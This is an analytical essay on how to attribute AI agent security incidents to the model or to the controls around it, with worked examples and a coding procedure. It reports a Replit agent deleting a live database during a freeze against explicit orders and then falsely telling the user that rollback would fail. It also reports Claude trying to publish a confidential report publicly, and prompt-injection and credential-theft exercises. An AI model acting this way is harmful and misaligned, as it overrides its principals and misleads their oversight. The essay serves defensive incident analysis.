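# Attributing AI agent security incidents to the model or to the system around it

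## Agents, incidents and the five layers of control

An AI agent is software that lets a language model choose which tools to use and decide what to do next from what they return. The tools may let it read files, run commands, query a database, send email or spend money. An incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, including in attacks that only researchers have demonstrated. When an agent deletes a company's database or sends the company's files to a stranger, investigators can examine both the model, which chose the action, and the permissions, sandbox and network rules around it, which allowed the action.

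Agents' access has grown quickly. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 post by Anthropic, says that a year earlier the company's engineers would have refused outright to give their model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine at Anthropic.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message.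 A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Two details matter for assigning blame. First, the model only produces text, and other software turns that text into a deleted file or a sent message, so a control can always be placed between the model's choice and the act. Second, tool results go into the same prompt as the user's instructions. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but according to the post, they cannot fix a language model in the same way and should work on reducing the risk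 and the impact.

A bad choice does harm only if the agent also has the means to carry it out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, illustrates this with prompt injection. The same attack, causing the same mistake by the model, may achieve little against an agent with narrow tools and a tight sandbox, but can leak data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

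Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of bad choices by an agent: it is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve, it makes an honest mistake about what an action will affect, a prompt injection hijacks it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see the last of these in practice. The cause matters much more to whoever trains the model than to whoever controls the agent's means of acting, since blocking an upload works regardless of why the agent attempted it.

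### One action through five layers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a small incident inside the company. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Four other layers of control could in principle also have stopped the report from being published, each using different information.

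**The model layer** is the model's decision to refuse, stop or ask before it acts. This layer has more information than any other, because the prompt holds the request, the error from the failed upload and everything else the agent has read. The model could have stopped and asked where to put the report. But it cannot be sure from the prompt who wrote a given piece of text, or whether someone has deceived the person typing. The developer builds this layer through training. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes placing Claude in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. A deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, can usually do little more than choose a model and write instructions for it.

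A model's robustness, or how reliably it avoids harmful actions, varies a lot between models and with the number of attempts an attacker makes. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs in July 2026, injections succeeded in 0.09% of attempts against newer Claude models with no further safeguards, and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.

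**The classifier** is a separate model or filter that inspects inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can block them. A classifier stopped the report. The classifier works mainly from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and by August 2026 Anthropic had added some facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public or private. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool results so that hostile text in them cannot reach it. The classifier therefore lacks some context. If the agent names a job that the user never mentioned, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. Judging consent is even harder. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but then treated something the user had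 said earlier as approval for it.

In March 2026 this classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic has since hardened it. The classifier does not check some actions, including file reads and edits inside the project folder. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a considerably higher miss rate across 253 actions, in good part because of those unchecked edits. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, and the deployer can specify which domains and repositories count as its own, what to block and what to exempt.

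**The permission system** is the set of rules that determine which actions the agent is authorised to take, including credentials, spending caps and human confirmation. Deployers and users mostly run it. Its rules depend on the tool, the arguments and the identity the agent acts under. A rule could have forbidden uploads to public sites, or the deployer could have given the agent no login for the site. Such rules don't account for an action's purpose. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about permission ceilings for each job role, which cannot distinguish between tasks within the role. If an engineer's agent may publish code on the site, a role-level rule will also let it publish the confidential report there.

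A person who has to confirm each upload could supply that judgement, but often does not. Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they get, according to Anthropic. The company also showed each of 1,053 paid testers one plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% caught it. About 17% caught it when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after fifty or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but the decline over a session looks like fatigue.

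**The sandbox** is the isolated environment that limits which files, machines and services the agent's code can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces these limits whatever the model is trying to do. The sandbox probably would not have protected the report, because the agent needed to read it to upload it anywhere.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that, among routine steps, asked it to send stored credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier would have had nothing anomalous to catch either. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic protect against such an attack. The product's developer often supplies the sandbox that enforces these limits, while the deployer decides whether to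 use it and how much access it allows. By default, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write only to the working folder but can read most of the computer.

**Egress control** limits what can leave the environment over a network, and where it can go. The deployer usually sets these rules, which were the last control that could have stopped the report from leaving. Claude Code's built-in filter decides by the destination's name and does not decrypt traffic, so it cannot inspect what is being sent. If the code-sharing site is not on the approved list, the filter blocks the upload. However, programmers routinely use such sites, so the site may well be on the list.

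Anthropic had a version of this problem in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The list of approved destinations had to include Anthropic's own service because the product cannot run without it. An outside report showed that a malicious file could get the agent to upload a user's documents to someone else's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now assumes that approving a destination gives the agent access to every function it can reach there.

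### Telling the layers apart

The Frontier Model Forum's brief, dated 3 June 2026, divides the system differently, into controls on the model, the surrounding system, the harness and tools. It separates the system controls into deterministic ones, such as sandboxes and network policy, and probabilistic ones, such as classifiers. Because research on prompt injection is still immature, the brief's main advice is not to rely on detection alone and to put limits that no text in the prompt can override outside the model's reasoning. The five layers here fit this scheme fairly well, except that the harness is not a separate layer, because several controls run in it. An incident report that blames "the harness" therefore does not identify which control failed.

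The permission and sandbox layers are the hardest to tell apart. Permission concerns what the agent is authorised to do, and the sandbox concerns what its code can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* draws a similar line for Codex, between a sandbox mode (what the agent can do technically) and an approval policy (when it must ask first). The two layers also act at different times. In Claude Code, permission rules apply to every tool and are checked before the tool runs, while the sandbox constrains shell commands and the programs they start for as long as they run. Suppose a user approves a command that runs a test suite, and the tests then open a connection to a live database. The permission check is already over, so any remaining barrier has to come from the sandbox, the network rules or the credentials that the tests hold.

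The two also differ in coverage. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* guide warns staff that the most common mistake is to assume the built-in sandbox restricts everything. The sandbox does not cover the agent's own file tools, and Codex's sandbox likewise does not cover third-party tools. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which applies an old test for security mechanisms to agents, states the general rule that a check outside the model is impossible to bypass only on the path it covers.

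Sandbox and egress control overlap in product settings, since OpenAI's sandbox mode also switches network access on and off. They still need separate entries in an incident record because, as Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* points out, an isolated agent can leak anything it can read if outgoing traffic is permitted.

A line in the prompt that tells the agent never to upload anything without asking belongs to the model layer, not the permission system, because it has no effect unless the model complies. Human confirmation is part of the permission system, since the harness holds the action until someone answers. If the deployer uses an automated reviewer to answer instead, the reviewer is a classifier. OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of its own use of such a reviewer: of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and got no review, 720 went to the reviewer, and it denied 7. If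 one of the 9,280 had done harm, the fault would be in where the sandbox boundary was set, since the action never reached the reviewer.

The order of the layers is also a convenience. Claude Code, for example, applies its permission rules before the classifier runs. Many agents lack some of the layers. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found safety controls ranging from essentially none to several layers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports on two systems that both let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access and an open outbound connection.

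Following one action at a time has a weakness. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a combination of actions can cause harm even when the agent was authorised to take each one. For example, an agent that is allowed to read an inbox and send email can leak the inbox by doing both. The Frontier Model Forum's brief relays one remedy, which is to deny an agent at least one of three things: private data, untrusted content, or a way to communicate with the outside. This requires considering all of the agent's permissions together, which a rule that examines single actions does not do.

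Chu, whose own scheme has seven layers, also argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This argument covers only detection, so it does not rule out layered defence. A network rule can keep a stolen file from leaving even if it detects nothing about the attack that caused the theft.

### Monitoring and response

The incident record should have a separate field for monitoring that detects harm after the action, because such monitoring limits the damage but does not stop the first step. In a long incident, a quick response could prevent most of the harm. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) treats this monitoring as separate from control. When security software flags something odd on an employee's machine, a triage agent reads Codex's logs of the original request, approvals, tool results and network decisions. It then gives the security team an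 assessment of whether the event was expected behaviour, a benign mistake or something worse.

Attribution depends on having useful logs. Codex exports no telemetry unless the deployer turns it on. Strong isolation can also limit monitoring. The virtual machine around Claude Cowork kept out customers' own detection software, and the logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards do not replace live monitoring. After a successful prompt injection, the log may show only an authorised call that completed normally.

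### Where to put the effort

Developers and deployers can both put in only limited effort, and they control different things. A developer can train the model for robustness and improve the classifier. A deployer cannot retrain the model but can tighten containment (the permission system, sandbox and egress control) by narrowing credentials, shrinking the sandbox and shortening the list of approved destinations. All of these measures make the agent somewhat less useful.

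The companies' advice leans towards containment. Anthropic says it has put most of its engineering effort into containment, and that many of its most surprising failures happened there too. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation tells deployers to fix the boundary first if their reviewer handles too many mundane requests. This advice reflects the experience of two firms that build both the model and the software around it, and a hospital or bank that rents an agent may face a different mix of failures. Analysts can check the advice against past incidents by identifying the last-opportunity layer in each one, which is the latest point at which a feasible control would have stopped the harm, and counting which layer comes up most often.

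## What it means to say a layer could have caught an incident

Counting last-opportunity layers only makes sense if analysts agree on what it means for a layer to have been able to stop an incident. A well-known case shows how easily people misunderstand each other on this. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system should have changed. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked at empty query results and violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

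Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use such a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a 20 July post, reproduced by LatestLY, that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. Both criticisms can be right. Lemkin's is about the model layer, because an order to an agent works only if the model follows it, while Masad's is about containment, because an agent doing development work should not have had access to live data.

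### Four questions that reports run together

Lemkin and Masad were answering different questions. An analyst can ask what started the harm, which layers failed, which layer had the last opportunity to stop it, and which fix would have taken the least effort. The agent's reaction to the empty queries started the harm, if its own account is right. The model layer failed, and so did some part of containment. Containment also had the last opportunity to stop the harm, though which part of it did depends on choices discussed in the rest of this section. Which fix would have taken the least effort is debatable. Replit began separating development databases from live ones over a weekend, but a backup that Lemkin knew he could rely on would also have limited the damage, even though the agent's action doesn't pass through a backup.

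For the question of what started the harm, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a detailed framework. They borrow from aviation, where investigators use a scheme called the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to trace an accident from the unsafe act back through its preconditions and supervision to the organisation. Their version for agents has three kinds of factor:

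- System factors stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the code around the model.
- Contextual factors belong to one deployment, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with too many privileges or a web page with hostile text.
- Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term carries no assumption that the agent thinks as people do.

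Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, and the other factors bring them about.

This framework's categories don't correspond to the five layers. An overprivileged tool counts as a contextual factor and a filter that misses a hostile instruction counts as a system factor, yet both are controls outside the model. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps because they want the categories to help people find corrective actions. But an analyst can complete the causal analysis and still not know which layer could have stopped the action. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, classifies what went wrong separately from where a defence acts. Its nine types of failure also overlap, so a compromised plug-in may lead to a prompt injection and then to an escalation of privileges, with a different possible defence at each stage.

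The field has few settled methods for deciding whether a layer could have caught an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. The work it reviews includes a 2024 demonstration of fault-tree analysis by Mylius, which uses language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could have produced it. Finding the last-opportunity layer is a much narrower task because it involves one action and a fixed sequence of controls.

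### A formal definition

Number the layers in the order in which a harmful action normally meets them: the model (1), the classifier (2), the permission system (3), the sandbox (4) and egress control (5). Take one harmful action and choose a standard *s*, which is a rule about how good a control the analyst may imagine at each layer. Let Bᵢ(*s*) = 1 if a control at layer *i*, built to that standard, would probably have stopped the action while still letting the agent do its assigned work, with everything else left as it was. Otherwise Bᵢ(*s*) = 0. The last-opportunity layer is then

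L(*s*) = max { *i* : Bᵢ(*s*) = 1 },

or in words, the largest *i* for which layer *i*, built to the stated standard, would have stopped the action. If no layer qualifies, the incident has no last-opportunity layer under that standard.

The condition about assigned work excludes controls that would prevent the incident only by preventing the work too, such as a sandbox that can reach nothing. The word "probably" is needed because models and classifiers do not behave the same way each time. In Anthropic's credential-theft exercise, for example, Claude held back in only one run of 25, so it would be odd to say that the model layer could have caught the theft. A reasonable threshold is that the control would have worked more often than not.

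Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of standard. At least four are in use, usually without anyone stating them:

- **The control as installed.** If harm occurred, no installed control stopped it, so L(*s*) normally has no value. The standard is still useful for near misses. When Claude Code tried to publish a confidential report, the classifier was the layer that stopped it.
- **The control correctly configured.** The analyst keeps the products that the deployer had and imagines them with the right settings. This tests the deployer's conduct.
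- **The best product then available.** The analyst may swap in anything that existed on the day of the incident, but nothing released afterwards. This tests what people chose to build or buy.
- **Any conceivable control.** This tests nobody's conduct, and gives an outer limit.

Each standard on this list permits everything the previous one permits, so relaxing the standard can only add layers to the set, and L(*s*) can only move outwards, towards egress control. Two analysts who agree on every fact may name different layers because one is thinking about settings and the other about an ideal product.

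In the Claude Cowork leak, the network filter had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own service, so even a correctly configured filter would have let the documents out to a stranger's account there. A filter that could tell the user's account from a stranger's would have stopped them. Egress control is therefore the last layer that could have caught the leak if the analyst may imagine any control, but it does not count if the analyst may only change the existing filter's settings.

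For most purposes, the best product available at the time seems the right standard, because it reflects what somebody could have done. From here on, "feasible" means feasible by that standard unless otherwise stated.

### What theories of causation add

Under the but-for test, the simplest test of causation, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. If all five layers failed, and any one of them would have prevented the harm had it worked, then each layer's failure is a but-for cause, and the test gives no reason to single out the last layer.

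Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no test into a degree. They count the smallest number of other things, *k*, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question, and set its degree of responsibility at 1/(*k*+1). Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so *k* = 0 and each has degree 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has degree 1/6. Repairing any one of the five failed layers would have been enough, so each has degree 1, like the supporters in the 6–5 election. These degrees add up to 5, so they are not shares of responsibility.

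Shares of responsibility come from a different calculation. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, calculate them with the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for splitting a joint result among the players. If we repair the five layers one at a time in a random order, the first repair prevents the harm and the other four add nothing. Each layer comes first in a fifth of the possible orders, so each gets 1/5. In one of the paper's examples, three players who could each have prevented the outcome get 1/3 each in the same way.

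If the agent instead had two open routes for sending data out, and closing only one would not have helped, each route matters only once the other is closed. So *k* = 1 and both routes have degree 1/2. The Shapley split also gives 1/2 each. The two measures differ if a refusal by the model would also have been enough on its own. The model then has degree 1 and each route has degree 1/2. In the Shapley split, repairing the model is decisive unless both routes are already closed, which happens in a third of the orders, so the model gets 2/3 and each route gets 1/6.

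| What would have prevented the harm | Degree of responsibility | Shapley split |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five layers | 1 each | 1/5 each |
| Closing both of two routes | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| A refusal by the model, or closing both routes | Model 1, each route 1/2 | Model 2/3, each route 1/6 |

Theorists disagree about whether an open route that the agent did not use bears any responsibility for an incident. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have if hers had not arrived first. They assign Suzy's throw a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy's 0, because only Suzy's throw caused anything. Baier and colleagues hold both throwers equally responsible, and point out that if two assassins fired at once, we would blame both, whichever bullet arrived first. Their answer is more useful for security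 work, because a deployer who closes only the route the agent took leaves the other one open.

Shapley shares are also flawed, because they depend on how finely the analyst divides the system. For the same incident, containment gets three of five shares if the analyst counts the permission system, sandbox and egress control as separate layers alongside the model and the classifier, but only one of three if the analyst counts them as a single layer.

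The degree of responsibility is also useful before anything goes wrong, and Chockler and Halpern suggest it as a measure of fault tolerance. If all five layers work and any one would be enough to keep the system safe, four would have to fail before safety depended on the remaining one, so each layer has degree 1/5. If the deployer removes four layers, the remaining one has degree 1. A near miss in which only the classifier prevented an incident is therefore worrying.

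These calculations leave out the order of events and what anyone knew. Baier and colleagues have a stricter measure that counts only those who knew they could prevent the outcome, and it gives some support to the last-opportunity rule. In their example, three people need first aid after a car accident, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first and third help, but the second and fourth do not. All the responsibility falls on the fourth, who knew that no one else could help the last victim, while the second could still count on someone else. A person who sees the full command on the screen and approves it is in much the same position as the fourth bystander. A network filter that receives only the name of a destination is not, because it has no information about what has already gone wrong.

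The standard also matters because blame depends on what the actor is expected to know. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the actor knew beforehand. By that measure, a doctor who gives a drug without knowing that it harms patients with high blood pressure has no blame. But a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known, and by that standard the blame is high. Judging a deployer by the correctly configured control similarly assumes that the deployer should have known what the documentation recommends.

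The degree of responsibility matches, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016). People also weigh what is normal, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) notes. That may be part of why news coverage of the Replit incident focused on the agent. An assistant that ignores an explicit order is startling, while a development tool connected to live data was normal for Replit's customers.

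### Swiss cheese and last clear chance

James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, a picture well known among accident investigators. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which people working directly with the system commit just before the accident, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create long before it. In the Replit incident, the deletion command was the active failure and the shared database was a latent condition.

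In Reason's Swiss cheese picture, no layer of defense has special status for coming last. He advised looking past the person directly involved in an accident, which for an agent means looking past the model. That advice supports paying attention to containment, wherever containment falls in the sequence.

The picture misleads readers who assume the holes are independent. Text that deceives a model may also deceive a classifier built on a similar model. A single design decision can also create holes in two layers. If a database holds both test data and customers' data, neither the permission system nor the sandbox can separate the two, so it is artificial to ask what would have happened if only one of these layers had worked.

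The legal doctrine of last clear chance depends on the sequence of events. Under the old common-law rule of contributory negligence, an injured person whose own carelessness had contributed to the accident could recover no damages. Courts softened this rule with last clear chance, which goes back to the 1842 English case *Davies v Mann*. The plaintiff had left a donkey fettered on a public road, and the defendant's wagon ran it over. The plaintiff could recover damages despite his carelessness because the driver could still have avoided the donkey.

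The last clear chance doctrine suited a system in which one side had to bear the whole loss. It lost most of its purpose when most American states adopted comparative negligence, which divides the loss by fault. Incident records are a fairly close parallel. If an analyst must name only one layer, the last one with an opportunity to prevent the harm is a reasonable choice, but there is much less need for such a tie-breaker when the analyst can describe all five. The chance must also be clear, since an opportunity to avoid harm matters little if nothing at that point could reveal the danger.

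### The built-in bias towards containment

The main objection to the last-opportunity rule is that it favours containment as the answer from the start. Containment comes last in the sequence, so the analyst must name it whenever a feasible containment control exists, however bad the model's decision was. The model can be the last-opportunity layer only if nothing after it could have helped. For example, an agent whose job is to write to customers might send one of them a false and damaging message. No permission rule or network filter could have blocked that message without also stopping the agent from doing its job.

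Which layers could have caught an incident also depends partly on the type of harm. Egress control is never one of them when an agent destroys data in place, because nothing leaves the environment, but it very often is for leaks. If the last-opportunity layer is mostly egress control in one catalogue and mostly the sandbox in another, the reason may be that the catalogues contain different proportions of leaks and deletions.

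Other tie-breaking rules have biases too. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security into seven architectural layers and assigned ambiguous papers to the lower layer, the one nearer the model. Someone who coded incidents that way would find more model failures from the same evidence than someone who looked for the last opportunity to catch each incident.

The best reply is to record the status of every layer and report both the first and the last opportunity to stop the action. The first-opportunity layer is F(*s*) = min { *i* : Bᵢ(*s*) = 1 }. It is biased toward early layers, whereas the last-opportunity layer, L, is biased toward late ones. Under the loosest standard, F is nearly always 1, because a model that always refuses to do harm is conceivable. If F and L are the same, only one layer could have stopped the action, and the order of the layers doesn't affect the attribution. If they are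 far apart, several controls could each have stopped it, and choosing one to blame is mostly a matter of convention.

This reveals the bias but does not remove it. A budget based only on last-opportunity counts would favour containment regardless of what the incidents were like. The reply also requires information on all five layers, which public accounts rarely provide.

### A coding procedure

The following steps turn the definition into something that two people can carry out separately and compare.

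1. **Fix the harm.** State what happened, to whom, and whether it was realized harm (a real party suffered it) or only a demonstration.
2. **Fix the action.** Find the agent's last act without which the harm would not have occurred. If an incident contains several harmful acts, code each one separately.
3. **List the evidence.** Note whether it consists of logs, configuration files, a company's statement, press reports or the agent's own explanation.
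4. **Give every layer a status**, using the table below.
5. **State the standard and test each layer against it.** Answer yes, no or unknown to the question of whether a control built to that standard would have stopped the action and still allowed the assigned work. Repeat for at least one other standard.
6. **Report the first and last opportunity together.** If an answer is unknown, give a range.
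7. **Record the rest separately:** what started the harm, the cheapest fix, and any monitoring or recovery that limited the damage.
8. **Have a second person repeat steps 1 to 7** without seeing the first set of answers, and keep a record of the disagreements.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Absent | No such control existed. For the model layer: the model never refused, stopped or asked. |
| Disabled | Someone had switched the control off. |
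| Misconfigured | The control ran with settings that let the action through. |
| Circumvented | The control ran as intended, and the action got past it. |
| Overruled | The control blocked or flagged the action, and a person or another component let it go ahead. |
| Held | The control stopped what it was there to stop. |
| Not applicable | The control could not affect this kind of harm. |
| Unknown | The evidence does not settle the matter. |

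Incident analyses need to distinguish guardrails that were absent from guardrails whose presence is unknown. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public agent incidents, treats a source's silence about guardrails as unknown and never as proof that there were none. A journalist who does not mention a classifier may not have asked about it.

Most of the good evidence for step 3 is held inside companies. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator would need: the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, documentation and change logs for the system, and details of each tool, including how the agent got access to it. They caution that the model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision. Some of this evidence is also soon deleted. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days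 by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies, while some business customers had agreements under which it kept nothing. An investigator who starts two months after an incident may have only press reports.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories don't establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or identified them as hostile and followed them anyway.

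### Coding the Replit deletion

The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", but the data was recovered. The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin later posted that it did. Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that reproduces another press account, credits Replit with the recovery. Either way, the harm was a temporary loss of live data, plus disruption and wasted work. This still counts as realized harm, and Kumar and colleagues treat it as a real loss.

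The agent's first harmful act was running the commands that deleted live records during the freeze. Its false statement about the rollback was a second harmful act and needs its own entry, because it could have turned a temporary loss into a lasting one. Permissions, the sandbox and network rules would not have stopped the false statement, since the agent only wrote a message to its user.

The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots, Masad's posts, and later product announcements. CPO Magazine reports that Masad promised a postmortem, and a published one with the command log could settle several of the entries below. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it "panicked instead of thinking", but this is weak evidence about causes, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not that answer is correct. In the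 terms of Ezell and colleagues, the agent may have misunderstood the empty results, and it certainly made a bad decision about what to do next.

The model layer's status is "absent" because the agent neither stopped nor asked. No account mentions a classifier, so that layer is marked "unknown".

The freeze appears to have been an instruction to the agent with no mechanism to enforce it. Kumar and colleagues note that the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. Masad responded to the complaint about the freeze by promising a mode for planning and chat only, in which the agent could not touch the code. HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* describes a similar mode in another coding tool, Continue.dev, which restricts the agent to read-only operations. Such a restriction belongs to the permission system and works whether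 or not the model follows instructions. Replit had none in place, so the permission system is "absent" too.

The sandbox entry is "absent" because Replit offered no built-in setting that would have separated live customer data from development data. In an announcement carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur, the company said its apps had until then used a single database for both. "Misconfigured" would imply that somebody had chosen the wrong setting. Egress control is "not applicable" because the agent destroyed the records without moving them.

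| Layer | Status | Correctly configured | Best product then available | Any conceivable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Classifier | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Permission system | Absent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox | Absent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Egress control | Not applicable | No | No | No |

With the best product then available, the last opportunity to catch the incident was the sandbox. Separate databases for development and live use were ordinary practice in software, and some Replit users had already set this up by connecting a database from an outside provider. The permission system could also have caught it, since database software has long let administrators issue accounts that can read records but not delete them. Neither control would have interfered with the assigned work, because the agent had no legitimate reason to change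 anything during a freeze. The first opportunity was therefore the permission system, or the model if a better one would have obeyed the freeze. Press accounts don't contain enough information to determine which, and researchers have since rebuilt a version of the incident to test what caused it.

If the analyst may only correct the settings of what Lemkin already had, neither the permission system nor the sandbox could have caught the incident, so only the model or the classifier might have. Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit, using its database and agent, and the main thing a customer could do within that product was give the agent clearer instructions. Replit, however, could change the containment. The same facts therefore point to the model under the stricter standard and to the sandbox under the looser one.

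Separating the development and production databases was probably the easiest fix, but Masad slightly overstated its effect when he said, according to Tom's Hardware, that it would "prevent this categorically". Replit's current documentation warns that an app may use a different database if its owner has added another connection, and in that case the built-in separation does not protect the data. Separation also does not stop an agent from wiping the development copy.

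Recovery is recorded in a separate field. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots that now include connected databases as well as code. A snapshot cannot stop a deletion, but it can limit the damage to a few hours of lost work if the user knows the snapshot exists and does not take the agent's word that it has failed.

### Permission system or sandbox?

Two careful coders could fill in the Replit table differently. One might argue that the agent legitimately needed to reach the database, since its development work used that database, and that the missing control was a rule about what the agent was authorised to do there. This coder would record the permission system as the last opportunity to catch the incident. The other might argue that code in a development environment should not be able to reach customers' records at all, and would record the sandbox instead.

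Replit's word "separation" could describe a change to permissions or to the sandbox. If the company gives the agent credentials that work only for the development database, it has changed a permission. If it also removes any connection between the development environment and the live database, it has changed the sandbox. If the agent somehow obtained the live database's password and still could not connect, the sandbox would be blocking it.

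The labels that users saw would not have helped a coder much. In *Development Database*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user reports that the database panel suddenly had that heading, even though the database held live data from real users. A coder who relied on the label would conclude that a boundary between development and live data already existed.

The disagreement changes the counts for individual layers but not the comparison between the model and containment, because both candidate layers belong to containment. Coders who cannot agree should record both layers and report the result for containment as a whole. Measuring how often coders would agree on the specific layer would require more than a single worked example.

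### When a trusted program does the damage

The case is harder when the agent never leaves its sandbox. Suppose the agent may write only to a project folder, and it writes only there. Later, a program outside the sandbox, which the user trusts, reads a file from the folder and acts on its contents with the user's full privileges. The harm happens outside the sandbox even though the agent obeyed every rule about what its code may reach. This is a version of the confused deputy problem in which the deputy is an ordinary program instead of, as is usual, the language model.

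Coders could disagree about whether the sandbox "held", because no process crossed the boundary, or was "circumvented", because the agent's influence did. The second reading seems better, because a sandbox is meant to limit what the agent can affect, and a file that an outside program will act on lets the agent affect things outside. If the sandbox had a setting to make such files read-only and the deployer had not used it, the right status is "misconfigured".

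The last opportunity is harder to assign to a layer, because the trusted program acted after all the layers around the agent had finished. It could have asked for confirmation before following a file that it had not created. Baier and colleagues consider a case in which one guard shoots a prisoner only because another guard had loaded a gun earlier. They divide the responsibility equally between the two guards, unless the shooter would have fired regardless, in which case the shooter bears all of it. The trusted program is like the guard who fired only because of what the other had done, since it would have done nothing harmful without the agent's file.

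The record should list the sandbox as the last-opportunity layer if a feasible write restriction would have protected the file without blocking the agent's work. It should list the outside program separately as a further missed chance. The program's maker may be a different company from the agent's developer, and may never have expected an agent to write the files the program reads.

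## What public incident catalogues record and leave out

An analyst needs many incidents to count last-opportunity layers, and researchers have collected several hundred. Five collections published in 2026 cover agents. Each has its own rules for what to include, how to count it and what to blame, and these rules account for much of what the collection appears to show.

### What each catalogue admits

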